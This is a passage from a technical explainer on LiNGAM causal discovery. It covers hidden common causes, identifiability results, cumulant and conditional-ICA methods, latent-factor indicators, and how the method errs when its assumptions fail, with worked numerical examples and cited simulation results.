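In the running example, PCA's first component is the average of the two variables, and ICA extracts e1 and e2. LiNGAM adds an arrow from x1 to x2 and an effect size of 0.8, which is enough to predict the effect of intervening on either variable.

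LiNGAM treats each source as the disturbance of one measured variable, but ICA does not justify that interpretation. The recordings from the two microphones discussed earlier have the same distribution as the running example, so LiNGAM would identify the first microphone's signal as a cause of the second's. In fact, one speaker reaches both microphones and is a hidden common cause of their signals, while LiNGAM assumes there are none.

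Like PCA, methods that minimise squared error lack the information needed to find the direction. NOTEARS, a popular example, looks for an acyclic graph in which each variable's direct causes predict it with the smallest squared error, and adds a penalty on the coefficients. In the running example, the two directions tie because both have a total squared error of 1.36 and a coefficient of 0.8. If x1 is multiplied by ten, the error is 100.36 for the correct arrow and 37 for the reversed one, so NOTEARS chooses the wrong arrow unless the penalty outweighs this difference. On simulated data that suited LiNGAM, Akinwande and Kolter found that DirectLiNGAM recovered the graph accurately. NOTEARS reached an average F1 score of 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and false arrows.

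Unlike most methods based on conditional independence, LiNGAM does not need faithfulness, the assumption that effects along different paths never cancel exactly. If the direct effect of a on c in the three-variable example is changed from −1.5 to −1.2, the effects along the two routes from a to c cancel, and a and c become independent. A method that assumes faithfulness would then omit the arrow between a and c. Because a and c are dependent given b, it would also treat both as causes of b, reversing the arrow between b and c. LiNGAM recovers all three arrows because the unmixing row for c, (1.2, −0.8, 1), contains the direct effects even when the routes cancel.

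LiNGAM draws causal arrows between whatever variables the researcher supplies. If those are the brightness values of pixels, it looks for arrows between pixels. It does not find new causal variables or give meaning to the hidden units of an autoencoder.

### Running LiNGAM on an autoencoder's codes

When an autoencoder supplies the variables and LiNGAM infers the causal arrows between them, the arrows depend on which code the network happens to learn. In the hundred-sensor example with uniform disturbances, each of these five codes allows perfect reconstruction.

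| First latent | Second latent | LiNGAM model of the latents |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | First causes second, effect 0.8 |
| x1 | x2 − 0.8 x1 | No arrow |
| x1 | x2 − 1.6 x1 | First causes second, effect −0.8 |
| x2 + 0.2 x1 | x2 − 0.8 x1 | Second causes first, effect 1 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | None fits |

The first four codes satisfy LiNGAM's assumptions exactly, so we cannot use a test of fit to choose between them. They match the four hidden models that ICA could not distinguish in the two-sensor example. We can construct a code that produces any given acyclic graph by choosing a matrix B′ for that graph and computing the latents as (I − B′)⁻¹e. The decoder's weights will adapt to undo the change.

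The fifth code fits no LiNGAM model, but the algorithms still return answers, which differ. ICA-LiNGAM estimates an effect of −1 from the difference to the sum and an effect of 0.11 the other way, and it keeps the one with the larger magnitude. If the network happened to store the difference on a scale more than three times as large, the arrow would point the other way. DirectLiNGAM ends with a regression, which finds no effect because the sum and difference are uncorrelated. For the same reason, it would find no effects between principal components, whatever the causal relations behind the data. A deep autoencoder can also make the relations between latents nonlinear, which violates LiNGAM's assumption of linearity.

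LiNGAM's arrows are therefore meaningful only if something other than reconstruction determines the latents. Interventions can do this, and so can labels, as in CausalVAE. It may be possible to learn more about hidden variables from observational data when the equations that link them are nonlinear. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (2024) studies this case for linear mixing and additive Gaussian noise. It groups the latents into layers by the length of the longest causal path from each latent to one that has no effects.

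## Hidden common causes and causal links between latents

LiNGAM assumes that no hidden variable influences two or more of the measured ones. Without this assumption, Ni writes the model as

x = Bx + Λh + e

Here h contains the hidden variables, which are independent and non-Gaussian like the disturbances, and Λ contains their direct effects. Solving for x gives

x = (I − B)⁻¹(e + Λh)

Each hidden variable therefore adds a source to the mixture. Two measured variables with one hidden common cause have three sources, so the mixing matrix A has two rows and three columns. In this overcomplete case, the data can still determine the columns of A, but there is no unmixing matrix from which to read B. ICA also returns the columns without labels, so we have to work out which belong to disturbances and which to hidden variables.

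### Canonical models

Different hidden structures can affect the measured variables in the same way, so it helps to simplify them first. In *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen define a canonical model as one in which each hidden variable has no causes, directly affects at least two measured variables, and has mean 0 and variance 1. No two hidden variables may have proportional effects.

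Any LiNGAM model with hidden variables reduces to this form. We can delete a hidden variable that affects nothing, and merge one that affects a single variable into that variable's disturbance. If a hidden variable has causes of its own, direct arrows can replace the paths through it. For example, if u = 2v + 4w + eu is hidden and y = 3u + ey, substituting for u gives y = 6v + 12w + (3eu + ey), where the term in brackets is y's new disturbance. The simplified model generates the same data and predicts the same effects of interventions on measured variables.

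The procedure subtracts the number of rows in the matrix A from the number of columns to get the number of hidden variables. It then tries every way of labelling that many columns as hidden variables and the rest as disturbances of measured variables. For each labelling, it checks whether the columns fit an acyclic graph and computes the effects. It discards any model that violates faithfulness. The remaining models are all the canonical models that fit the data.

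### An effect of 0.5 or 1.5

The smallest ambiguous case has one hidden variable L, which directly adds 1 to both x1 and x2 for each unit, while x1 affects x2 by 0.5:

x1 = L + e1

x2 = 0.5 x1 + L + e2 = 1.5 L + 0.5 e1 + e2

The columns of A are (1, 1.5) for L, (1, 0.5) for e1 and (0, 1) for e2. Because A has three columns and two rows, there is one hidden variable, so there are three labellings to try.

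| Column labelled as hidden | Remaining columns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | x1 causes x2, effect 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) and (0, 1) | x1 causes x2, effect 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1.5) and (1, 0.5) | No acyclic model |

The third labelling fails because, in an acyclic model, the disturbance of the later variable cannot reach the earlier one, so one of the remaining columns must contain a zero. The second labelling exchanges the roles of L and e1. It treats L as the disturbance of x1 and e1 as the hidden common cause:

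x2 = 1.5 x1 − e1 + e2

Substituting x1 = L + e1 gives the original formula for x2, so the two models produce the same observations. But setting x1 to 1 by intervention gives x2 a mean of 0.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. If L and e1 have equal variances, an ordinary regression of x2 on x1 gives a slope of 1, which is wrong in both models.

The hidden variable's direct effects on x1 and x2 have the same sign in the first model and opposite signs in the second. Someone who knows from outside knowledge which is true can choose the right model.

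Hoyer and colleagues tested the procedure on randomly generated models. When they supplied the exact matrix A, the set it returned always contained exactly one model with the same causal effects as the original. With small errors in A, one of the models was still close to the original, but the method could fail when the errors were large enough to obscure which entries were zero. They also demonstrated the method on simulated observations, but with only three measured variables and one hidden one, and they supplied the distributions of all the disturbances.

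### What the zeros determine

In the example, both valid models have an arrow from x1 to x2. Salehkaleybar, Ghassami and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables*, prove more generally that, under faithfulness, the data determine which measured variables are upstream of which. The data do not always determine the sizes of the effects.

The proof uses the positions of the zeros in A. If x1 is upstream of x2, everything that influences x1 also influences x2, so no column has a non-zero entry for x1 and a zero for x2. The column for the disturbance of x2 has the opposite pattern, with a zero for x1 and a non-zero entry for x2. If L is a common cause and there is no arrow between x1 and x2, both patterns occur, in the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1).

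The zeros also determine how many models fit. A column can represent the disturbance of x1 only if its zeros are in the same places as those of the true column. Salehkaleybar and colleagues count the candidates for each measured variable and multiply the counts. In the example, x1 has two candidates and x2 has one, which gives two models. Trying every labelling instead is much slower for large systems. Ten measured variables and five hidden ones give 3,003 labellings.

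A third measurement can remove the ambiguity. Suppose we also observe x3 = L + e3, which L affects but x1 does not. The column of L is now (1, 1.5, 1) and that of e1 is (1, 0.5, 0), so only the second column can belong to the disturbance of x1. If we swapped the two roles, e1 would have to influence x3 along two paths that cancel exactly, which faithfulness rules out. More generally, the total effects are unique if no hidden variable influences exactly the same set of measured variables as a measured variable does, counting each measured variable as influencing itself. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) gives graphical conditions for deciding whether a particular effect is identifiable when others are not.

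Salehkaleybar and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from the two-variable graph with every direct effect set to 0.9. The two possible effects of x1 on x2 are then 0.9 and 1.9. They estimated A with reconstruction ICA. The columns from one resample of the data imply effects of about 0.86 and 1.91, and ten resamples were enough to locate the zeros in A correctly.

Faithfulness is essential here, although LiNGAM does not need it when there are no hidden variables. Suppose the effect of x1 on x2 is −1 instead of 0.5, so that the two influences of L on x2 cancel. Then x1 = L + e1 and x2 = −e1 + e2. The same data also fit a model with no arrow between x1 and x2, in which e1 is a hidden common cause, and a model in which x2 affects x1 by −1. A researcher who assumes faithfulness will wrongly choose the model without an arrow.

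### Direction without an error guarantee

Identifiability concerns what can be learned from the exact distribution, but researchers have only a finite sample. *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (Genin, 2021) shows that, without hidden variables, a method can eventually find the causal direction while keeping its chance of giving a wrong one to at most 5 per cent at every sample size. The method may decline to answer until it has enough data, and nobody can say in advance how much it needs.

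With hidden common causes, a method can still converge to the right direction, but Genin proves that none can also keep the chance of a wrong answer below a fixed limit at every sample size. The proof starts from a model in which x1 causes x2 and there are no hidden variables:

x1 = U1 + V1, x2 = x1 + U2 + V2

U1 and U2 are non-Gaussian, while V1 and V2 are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Each disturbance as a whole is non-Gaussian, so this is a valid LiNGAM model. Because of the symmetry of Gaussians under rotation, we can write V1 = Z1 + Z2 and V2 = Z1 − Z2, where Z1 and Z2 are also independent Gaussians. This gives

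x1 = U1 + Z1 + Z2, x2 = U1 + U2 + 2Z1

The same data fit a reversed model in which x2 causes x1, with Z1 and U2 as hidden common causes:

x1 = x2 − Z1 − U2 + Z2

The reversed model breaks two rules, because Z1 and Z2 are Gaussian and the influences of U2 on x1 cancel exactly. But we can add a tiny non-Gaussian part to Z1 and Z2 and make the cancellation slightly incomplete. This gives a valid, faithful model in which x2 causes x1, and its data can be as close as we like to the first model's.

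If a method converges to the right direction, then at some sample size its output must be, with high probability, that x1 causes x2 when the first model is true. For that sample size, we can choose a reversed model so similar to the first that the method almost always gives the same answer, which is wrong for the reversed model. With much more data, the output would change to x2 causes x1. A researcher who sees a confident answer cannot know whether a larger sample would reverse it.

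The uncertainty is about the direction of causation. Genin shows that if the sizes of the effects have a known limit, a test with a controlled error rate can still establish that the data require a hidden common cause. To regain control of errors in direction, he suggests assuming that effects never come close to cancelling, that disturbances never come close to being Gaussian, or that no disturbance contains an independent Gaussian part. He considers the last assumption about as plausible as non-Gaussianity itself and thinks it would probably work. Uniform disturbances satisfy it, but a measured variable that includes Gaussian sensor noise does not.

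### Cumulants instead of the full matrix

Overcomplete ICA algorithms often get stuck in local optima and usually require the number of hidden variables as input. *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (Schkoda, Robeva and Drton, 2024) uses cumulants to avoid both problems.

In the two-variable example, let ck be the fourth-order cumulant in which x2 appears k times and x1 appears 4 − k times. If x1 appears at least once, e2 contributes nothing. L and e1 each contribute their own fourth cumulant multiplied by bᵏ, where b is 1.5 for L and 0.5 for e1. If L and e1 are uniform with variance 1, c0, c1, c2 and c3 are −2.4, −2.4, −3.0 and −4.2.

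The two values of b are the roots of some quadratic equation b² = sb − p. Each contribution to the cumulants grows by a factor of b when k increases by one, so the cumulants follow the same rule:

c2 = s c1 − p c0, c3 = s c2 − p c1

Solving these equations gives s = 2 and p = 0.75, so the roots of the quadratic are 0.5 and 1.5. These are the two possible effects, and calculating them doesn't require estimating the distributions of the sources.

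Schkoda and colleagues find the causal direction by adding an equation from the third-order cumulants. This gives three equations for two unknowns, which are generally consistent only if x1 is the upstream variable. The third-order cumulants are all zero when the disturbances are symmetric, so the test then needs higher orders. The algorithm also uses this test to find the number of hidden variables, starting from zero and adding one at a time until the equations are consistent.

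With more than two measured variables, the algorithm looks for one that has no measured causes, estimates its effects, removes its influence from the cumulants and repeats. Each step requires enough other measured variables to tell the chosen variable's hidden causes apart. Each additional hidden cause shared by a pair of variables also requires higher-order cumulants, which are sensitive to outliers and need large samples.

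In simulations on six graphs, Schkoda and colleagues compared their algorithm with reconstruction ICA, to which they gave the true number of hidden variables. A larger share of the causal paths their algorithm reported were real, but it missed more of the existing ones. Its estimates of effect sizes were worse in small samples, and its accuracy fell in larger graphs because errors accumulated from step to step. It needed only an upper limit on the number of hidden variables behind any pair, and setting this limit one too high did little harm.

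### Conditional ICA

In *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) use conditional ICA to look for an invertible matrix W such that the entries of Wx are independent of one another given the hidden variables. They do not try to separate the hidden variables from the disturbances.

In the example with x3, the matrix I − B has this property. It turns the measured variables into

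x1 = L + e1, x2 − 0.5 x1 = L + e2, x3 = L + e3

which are independent given L. Since L is not observed, we cannot test this directly. But if four quantities depend on each other only through one hidden variable, their covariances satisfy equations such as

cov(z1, z3) cov(z2, z4) = cov(z1, z4) cov(z2, z3)

With at least four measured variables and one hidden common cause, the algorithm can search for W using covariances alone. With three measured variables, it uses tests of independence.

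Exchanging L and e1 still produces a wrong solution. The quantities x1, x2 − 1.5 x1 and x3 − x1 are independent given e1. The matrix for this solution has five non-zero entries, while the true matrix, I − B, has four. Exchanging L with e3 gives a matrix with six, and exchanging L with e2 gives one with seven. Xia and colleagues prove that no solution is ever sparser than the true one, even if the causal graph is dense. The true solution is the only sparsest one if every measured variable shares a hidden cause with another measured variable that it does not directly affect. For x1, that variable is x3. Without x3, the solutions in which x1 has an effect of 0.5 or 1.5 on x2 both have three non-zero entries, so conditional ICA finds the arrow but not its strength.

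The researchers enumerated all 32,768 graphs with one hidden variable behind six measured ones in a fixed causal order. On average, the true matrix had 13.5 non-zero entries and the next sparsest solution had 15.7. In theory, recovering the whole graph also requires that each hidden variable has at least three neighbours, including two effects, and that measured variables never influence hidden ones.

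In simulations with 20,000 observations, conditional ICA averaged F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.78 on four graphs. On one of them, where the measured variables also influenced each other, all four competing methods scored zero because the graph violated their assumptions. Conditional ICA's advantage was less consistent on the other graphs. With 10,000 observations, one competitor scored 0.80 on one of these graphs and conditional ICA scored 0.67. Scores also varied widely between runs, and ten runs per setting are too few to rank the methods reliably.

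### Choosing the least dependent order

Suzuki (2026), in *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery*, looks for a causal order without trying to locate the hidden variables. For each order, his method regresses every variable on the earlier ones. It then chooses the order whose disturbances have the least total dependence. This comparison needs only the entropies of single variables, as with the pairwise likelihood ratio in DirectLiNGAM. The method estimates these entropies with a Bayesian model that assumes Student-t distributions for the individual disturbances and a Gaussian form for the dependence between them.

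In simulations with hidden common causes, this method often recovered the order more accurately than ICA-LiNGAM and DirectLiNGAM. Suzuki proves that the estimate of dependence approaches the true value as the sample grows, but the least dependent order need not be the causal one. In the two-variable example with uniform sources, suppose L and e1 have a standard deviation of 1 and e2 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The negentropies of the first variable and the residual of the second then add up to 0.030 if x1 comes first and 0.061 if x2 comes first. A higher total means more non-Gaussianity and less dependence, so the criterion puts x2 first and reverses the causal direction, even with unlimited data. Even when the order is right, the regression gives a slope of 1 instead of the true 0.5.

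Salehkaleybar and colleagues describe an earlier Bayesian method by Shimizu and Bollen that compares the two possible causal directions for a single pair of variables. It assumes that the combined influence of the hidden variables follows a multivariate t-distribution. Repetitive causal discovery, by Maeda and Shimizu, is more cautious. According to Ni, it infers upstream relations from residuals and marks the pairs that hidden variables affect. Schkoda and colleagues note that it leaves the causal direction within these pairs undecided. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) does not require non-Gaussian disturbances when the data come from several domains in which the hidden variables have different distributions.

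### Indicators and zeros

In some studies, the hidden variables are the ones of interest. A psychologist may want to know whether one trait influences another but have only questionnaire answers as indicators of each. ICA recovers the product of the measurement matrix and the causal model but cannot separate the two. Indicators that respond to only one hidden variable can make it possible to separate them.

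Suppose x1 and x2 from the running example are hidden, three sensors measure only x1, and three others measure only x2. Apart from sensor noise, the mixing matrix has these columns:

e1: (1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8)

e2: (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6)

A model with two independent latents, e1 and 0.6 e2, also fits the data, but e1 would have to act directly on all six sensors. If each sensor measures only one latent, this model is impossible. The influence of e1 on the last three sensors must then pass through x2, which implies an arrow from x1 to x2 with an effect of 0.8.

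Shimizu, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Estimation of linear non-Gaussian acyclic models for latent factors*, turn this idea into a method. Their model has one equation for the latents and another for the measurements:

f = Bf + d, x = Gf + e

The latents f follow a LiNGAM model with disturbances d, and the matrix G determines how the latents affect the measured variables. Each latent must have at least three pure indicators, which are measured variables that no other latent directly causes. The measurement errors e may be Gaussian.

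The method first uses an existing algorithm to find the groups of pure indicators. In G, it then sets each indicator's weights on the other latents to zero and estimates the remaining weights by factor analysis. Three indicators are enough to determine the weights from covariances. If a latent with variance 1 affects three indicators with weights a, b and c, their covariances are ab, ac and bc, and we can calculate a² as (ab)(ac)/(bc). Two indicators would give only the product ab. ICA then estimates the product G(I − B)⁻¹. Since G is known, the method can solve for B and put the latents in causal order as LiNGAM does.

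In simulations with four latents, 24 measured variables and 1,000 observations, most estimates were close to the true values. The ICA step is an approximation that ignores measurement error, so it works best when the errors are small or each latent has many indicators.

### The generalized independent noise condition

The method of Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, needs only two pure indicators per latent. Let a1 and a2 be noisy measurements of x1, and let b1 and b2 be noisy measurements of x2, all with independent, non-Gaussian errors. DirectLiNGAM would regress b1 on a1, but the error in a1 makes the slope too small, and part of x1 remains in the residual. The second indicator solves this problem. Instead of an ordinary residual, we choose the combination of a1 and b1 that is uncorrelated with a2:

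b1 − 0.8 a1 = 0.6 e2 + errors of b1 and a1

This combination contains no trace of x1, so it is independent of a2. In the other direction, we choose the combination that is uncorrelated with b2:

a1 − 0.8 b1 = 0.36 e1 − 0.48 e2 + errors of a1 and b1

It contains both e1 and e2, as b2 does, so the two are dependent. The asymmetry shows that x1 causes x2.

The general condition applies to two groups of measured variables, Y and Z. It holds if every weighted sum of Y that is uncorrelated with all of Z is also independent of Z, and at least one such non-zero sum exists. We can also use the condition to group the indicators. The difference a1 − a2 contains only measurement errors and is independent of b1 and b2, so a1 and a2 belong in the same group. No non-zero weighted sum of a1 and b1 is uncorrelated with both a2 and b2, so a1 and b1 belong in different groups. Xie and colleagues extend this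 to cases where several latents affect the same pair of measured variables, which requires more indicators.

Their theory requires that measured variables influence neither the latents nor each other. *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations*, by Li and Liu (2025), relaxes both restrictions. In its example, advertising affects consumers' interest, which is hidden. Interest affects product views and sales, and views also affect sales directly. The algorithm still needs each latent to have at least two pure effects and three neighbours. Li and Liu prove that if this assumption fails, the algorithm reports an error instead of returning a false graph.

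With nonlinear measurements, covariances can no longer be used to determine how many latents connect two groups of indicators. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, replace the covariances with second derivatives of the log density. Under conditions that limit how the latents affect the density, the rank of the resulting matrix equals the smallest number of latents that can account for all the dependence between the groups. This can locate the latents, but it leaves the direction of some causal links undetermined. If x1 and x2 were the only latents, the method would find that they are connected but not which one is the cause.

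### Zeros in an autoencoder

The decoder of an ordinary autoencoder connects every latent to every output, and the loss does not penalize these connections. For the six sensors, a code made of e1 and e2 is therefore as good as one made of x1 and x2.

Someone who knows the groups could build a linear decoder in which the first latent affects only the first three outputs and the second affects only the last three. Perfect reconstruction would then force the latents to equal x1 and x2 up to scale, and LiNGAM could find the direction of the causal link between them. Such groups are often unavailable for images. In the light tunnel, a pixel's brightness depended on both the lights and the filters, so the pixel was not a pure indicator of any one input.

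Sparse autoencoders do produce many zeros, but in the code, and each latent can still affect every output.

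## How LiNGAM errs when its assumptions fail

LiNGAM returns a causal order for any dataset, even one that violates its assumptions. Some violations only increase the number of observations it needs, but others make it converge to the wrong answer, so a larger sample makes the wrong causal direction look more certain.

### Dependent disturbances

Two disturbances can be uncorrelated and still tend to be large at the same time. Mesters, Ribot and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity*, construct an example in which a common factor σ multiplies both:

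e1 = σZ1, e2 = σZ2

Z1 and Z2 are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, like the sources in the running example. σ² is independent of both and equals 0.1 in half the cases and 1.9 in the other half, much as a market has calm and turbulent weeks. The disturbances still have variance 1 and correlation 0, but their squares have a covariance of 0.81.

ICA relies on the rule that mixing independent sources brings excess kurtosis closer to zero. When the disturbances share σ, mixing them moves it further from zero. Each disturbance has an excess kurtosis of only 0.26, because the short tails of the uniform distribution nearly offset the heavy tails that turbulence creates. In the equal mixtures of e1 and e2, the uniform parts partly average out but the swings in σ do not, so the excess kurtosis rises to 1.34. With two variables, JADE in effect looks for the rotation that maximizes the sum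 of the outputs' squared excess kurtoses. That sum is 0.13 for the true disturbances and 3.61 for the equal mixtures, so JADE returns the mixtures.

ICA-LiNGAM can reverse the arrow even with unlimited data. Mesters and colleagues prove that if both disturbances have the same positive excess kurtosis k, JADE fails whenever the covariance of their squares exceeds k/3. In their example, where x2 = x1 + e2, ICA-LiNGAM estimates that x2 causes x1 with an effect of 0.5. In the running example with the same σ, it would estimate an effect of 0.71 from x2 to x1 and one of 0.2 from x1 to x2, then keep the larger and so reverse the arrow. The kurtosis version of FastICA fails in the same way.

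DirectLiNGAM can also fail, because it looks for the direction in which predictor and residual are least dependent. In the example of Mesters and colleagues, the covariance between the squared predictor and the squared residual is 0.81 in the correct direction and 0.28 in the wrong one, so using this covariance to measure dependence would select the wrong direction.

Their solution, LiMIAM (linear mean-independent acyclic model), allows earlier disturbances in the causal order to help predict the spread of a later one, but not its average. The causal direction can then be identified by checking whether the average residual varies with the predictor. In the running example with the shared σ, the average of x2 − 0.8 x1 is zero at every value of x1, while the average of x1 − 0.8 x2 varies with x2. When x2 is at its maximum of 3.34, the latter residual must be −0.29. The algorithm, DirectLiMIAM,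 proceeds like DirectLiNGAM, but at each step it picks the variable that least helps predict the average residuals of the others.

Mesters and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM and DirectLiMIAM on simulated graphs of two to six variables with 500 observations each. When the disturbances were independent, neither algorithm had a systematic advantage. When the spread or shape of each disturbance depended on earlier ones, DirectLiNGAM found the correct order much less often in many settings, while DirectLiMIAM remained fairly accurate. These simulations favour DirectLiMIAM because all the disturbances satisfied its assumption.

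The weaker assumption still excludes some plausible data. If Z1 and Z2 are Gaussian instead of uniform, average residuals are zero in both directions, so DirectLiMIAM cannot tell which way the arrow points. JADE cannot tell either, because every rotation gets the same score. The assumption also cannot be weakened much further. Mesters and colleagues base one of their identification results on covariances and one higher order of moments. They prove that dropping any one of that result's conditions on the disturbances can leave the order undetermined.

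### Nonlinear relations and the kurtosis rule

Some people suspect that ICA-based causal discovery in effect draws arrows from variables with higher kurtosis to variables with lower kurtosis, because ICA often works by maximising kurtosis.

This is nearly right in simple linear cases, as long as we compare magnitudes. In the running example, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 for the cause, x1, and −0.65 for the effect. The effect is closer to Gaussian because it is a mixture of two sources, while x1 is a single source.

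The rule can fail when the disturbances have different distributions. Suppose e1 is Gaussian and e2 follows a Laplace distribution. The excess kurtosis is then 0 for x1 and 0.39 for x2, so the rule would identify x2 as the cause. LiNGAM would still identify x1, because only the regression of x2 on x1 leaves a residual that is independent of the predictor.

Thresholds can make the rule reverse cause and effect. Let x1 be a Gaussian temperature with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x2 be an alarm that equals 1 when x1 is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The alarm is on in only 2.3 per cent of cases, so its excess kurtosis is about 39. The temperature's is 0, so the rule wrongly implies that the alarm causes the temperature.

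This refutes the rule of thumb, but LiNGAM uses more information than the kurtosis of each variable. The extra information does not help in this example. With both variables scaled to variance 1, the squares of the predictor and the residual have a covariance of 3.59 in the correct direction and −0.74 in the wrong one, so a version of DirectLiNGAM that used this covariance to measure dependence would also make the alarm the cause.

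Milder nonlinearity can have the same effect. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, simulated a cause X with a truncated exponential distribution and an effect

Y = β sign(X − a) |X − a|ʳ + noise

The simulations used 100 datasets of 3,000 observations for each of three values of r. DirectLiNGAM found the correct direction in every dataset when r was 1, which makes the relation linear, and the wrong direction in every dataset when r was 1.5 or 3. A straight line cannot fit the curve, so the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions, and the direction with less dependence need not be the causal one. The simulations cover only one family of curves and one distribution for the cause, so they do not establish how often nonlinearity reverses the inferred direction in general.

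### Nearly Gaussian disturbances

If the disturbances are close to Gaussian but not exactly so, the correct direction is still identifiable, but finding it can take a lot of data. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, consider disturbances drawn from a non-Gaussian distribution with probability β and from a Gaussian one otherwise. For small β, the difference between the data distributions of two models with the same covariances is roughly proportional to β. The random error in estimating a distribution from n observations shrinks like 1/√n. If β shrinks at that rate or faster as the sample grows, the extra data never make the two models distinguishable.

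Sokol and colleagues tested this on two models like the forward and reverse models of the running example, but with a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The non-Gaussian part of the disturbances was exponential. When the non-Gaussian share β fell as n^(−1/4), which is about 7 per cent at 50,000 observations, the probability of detecting the difference between the models approached 1, but when β fell as 1/√n, about 0.4 per cent at 50,000 observations, the probability levelled off below 1. As a rough guide, a non-Gaussian share ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many observations. These results concern the information in the data, and the paper leaves open how closely algorithms such as FastICA approach the limit.

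Prakash and colleagues also tested DirectLiNGAM on linear data with a Gaussian cause and 3,000 observations. It was right in all 100 datasets when the noise was clearly non-Gaussian and in 96 when the noise was only slightly non-Gaussian. When the noise was also Gaussian, it was right in 45, which is close to chance.

### Measurement error

A disturbance in x1 affects x2, but an error in recording x1 does not. For example, a one-degree error in a thermometer reading does not change how fast ice melts. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) stresses this difference and notes that measured quantities typically do not cause one another, even when the variables they represent do.

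Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, point out that the true variable then acts as a hidden common cause of the measured ones. Suppose we record x1 in the running example with an independent error n1 of variance v:

m1 = e1 + n1, x2 = 0.8 e1 + 0.6 e2

Regressing x2 on m1 gives a slope of 0.8/(1 + v), or 0.64 when v is 0.25. The residual therefore contains both e1 and n1 and depends on m1. Error in recording x2 would be harmless here because it would become part of x2's disturbance.

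Only a large error can reverse the inferred arrow. If the error is uniform and we again compare covariances of squares, the comparison favours the wrong direction once the error accounts for more than 36 per cent of the variance of m1, however large the sample. Errors of this size are not extreme by the field's standards. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) describes a benchmark with error levels from 0.2 to 0.8.

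Measurement error also affects methods based on conditional independence. Zhang and colleagues consider a variable that causes two others, so that the two effects are independent given the cause's true value. Suppose each effect has a correlation of 0.8 with the cause, and we measure the cause with an error whose standard deviation is half that of the cause. Their formula then gives a correlation of 0.26 between the effects after controlling for the measured cause. A method that ignores the measurement error would tend to add an arrow between them.

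*Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) connects linear models with measurement error to linear models with hidden variables, so the methods for hidden variables become relevant. In our example, the mixing matrix of m1 and x2 has the columns (1, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 0.6). Overcomplete ICA could estimate them, but they fit three explanations:

- The true x1 causes x2, and we recorded x1 with an error.
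- The true x2 causes x1, and 0.6 e2 is an error in recording x2.
- A third variable causes both.

Knowing the distribution of the measurement errors can settle the matter. By Forré's theorem on ICA with noise, the mixing matrix is identifiable if the errors are Gaussian and no disturbance has a Gaussian part. The term 0.6 e2 is uniform, so under these conditions it cannot be a measurement error. If no other variables are involved, x1 must be the cause. Forré notes that the standard heavy-tailed source distributions also have no Gaussian part. Ordinary LiNGAM does not use the error distribution, because it has no term for measurement error.

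### Unmodelled common causes

A hidden common cause makes the predictor and residual dependent in both directions. LiNGAM still picks the direction in which they are less dependent, and in the earlier example that direction was wrong even with unlimited data.

In *ParceLiNGAM*, Tashiro, Shimizu and colleagues (2013) simulated networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables with hidden common causes and recorded the share of pairs that each method put in the right causal order. Guessing would score about 0.5.

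| Variables | Observations | ICA-LiNGAM | DirectLiNGAM | ParceLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 500 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Tripling the sample did not improve ICA-LiNGAM, which suggests that its errors came from the hidden causes rather than a shortage of data. DirectLiNGAM improved in all three networks, but even with 1,500 observations it scored at least 0.10 below ParceLiNGAM in each.

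ParceLiNGAM, the method of Tashiro and colleagues, tests whether predictors and residuals are independent before it accepts an order. It builds the causal order from the top, as DirectLiNGAM does, and stops when the test rejects independence for every remaining variable. It then works upward from the bottom, looking for a variable whose residual is independent of all the others. If some variables are still unordered, it tries subsets, because a common cause of two variables does not confound a subset that omits one of them. It leaves the remaining pairs undecided, and the scores in the table exclude them. In theory, it can order eight of the ten pairs in the five-variable network.

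Trying subsets makes ParceLiNGAM slow. With 15 variables and 1,500 observations, it took 19 hours, while DirectLiNGAM took 44 seconds. ParceLiNGAM's advantage in accuracy also shrank on more realistic data. Tashiro and colleagues used simulated brain scans of ten regions and removed one region to create a hidden common cause. With an hour of simulated scanning, ParceLiNGAM got the order right for 60 per cent of the causally connected pairs it ordered. DirectLiNGAM got 45 per cent of its pairs right and ICA-LiNGAM 47 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

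### Bootstrap support and tests that can decline to answer

Researchers often check a LiNGAM result with the bootstrap. They draw many samples from their data, with replacement, run the algorithm on each sample and count how often each arrow reappears. This shows how sensitive the result is to the sample, but it cannot detect an error that all the samples share. In nonlinear simulations by Prakash and colleagues, the wrong direction had an average bootstrap support of 100 per cent.

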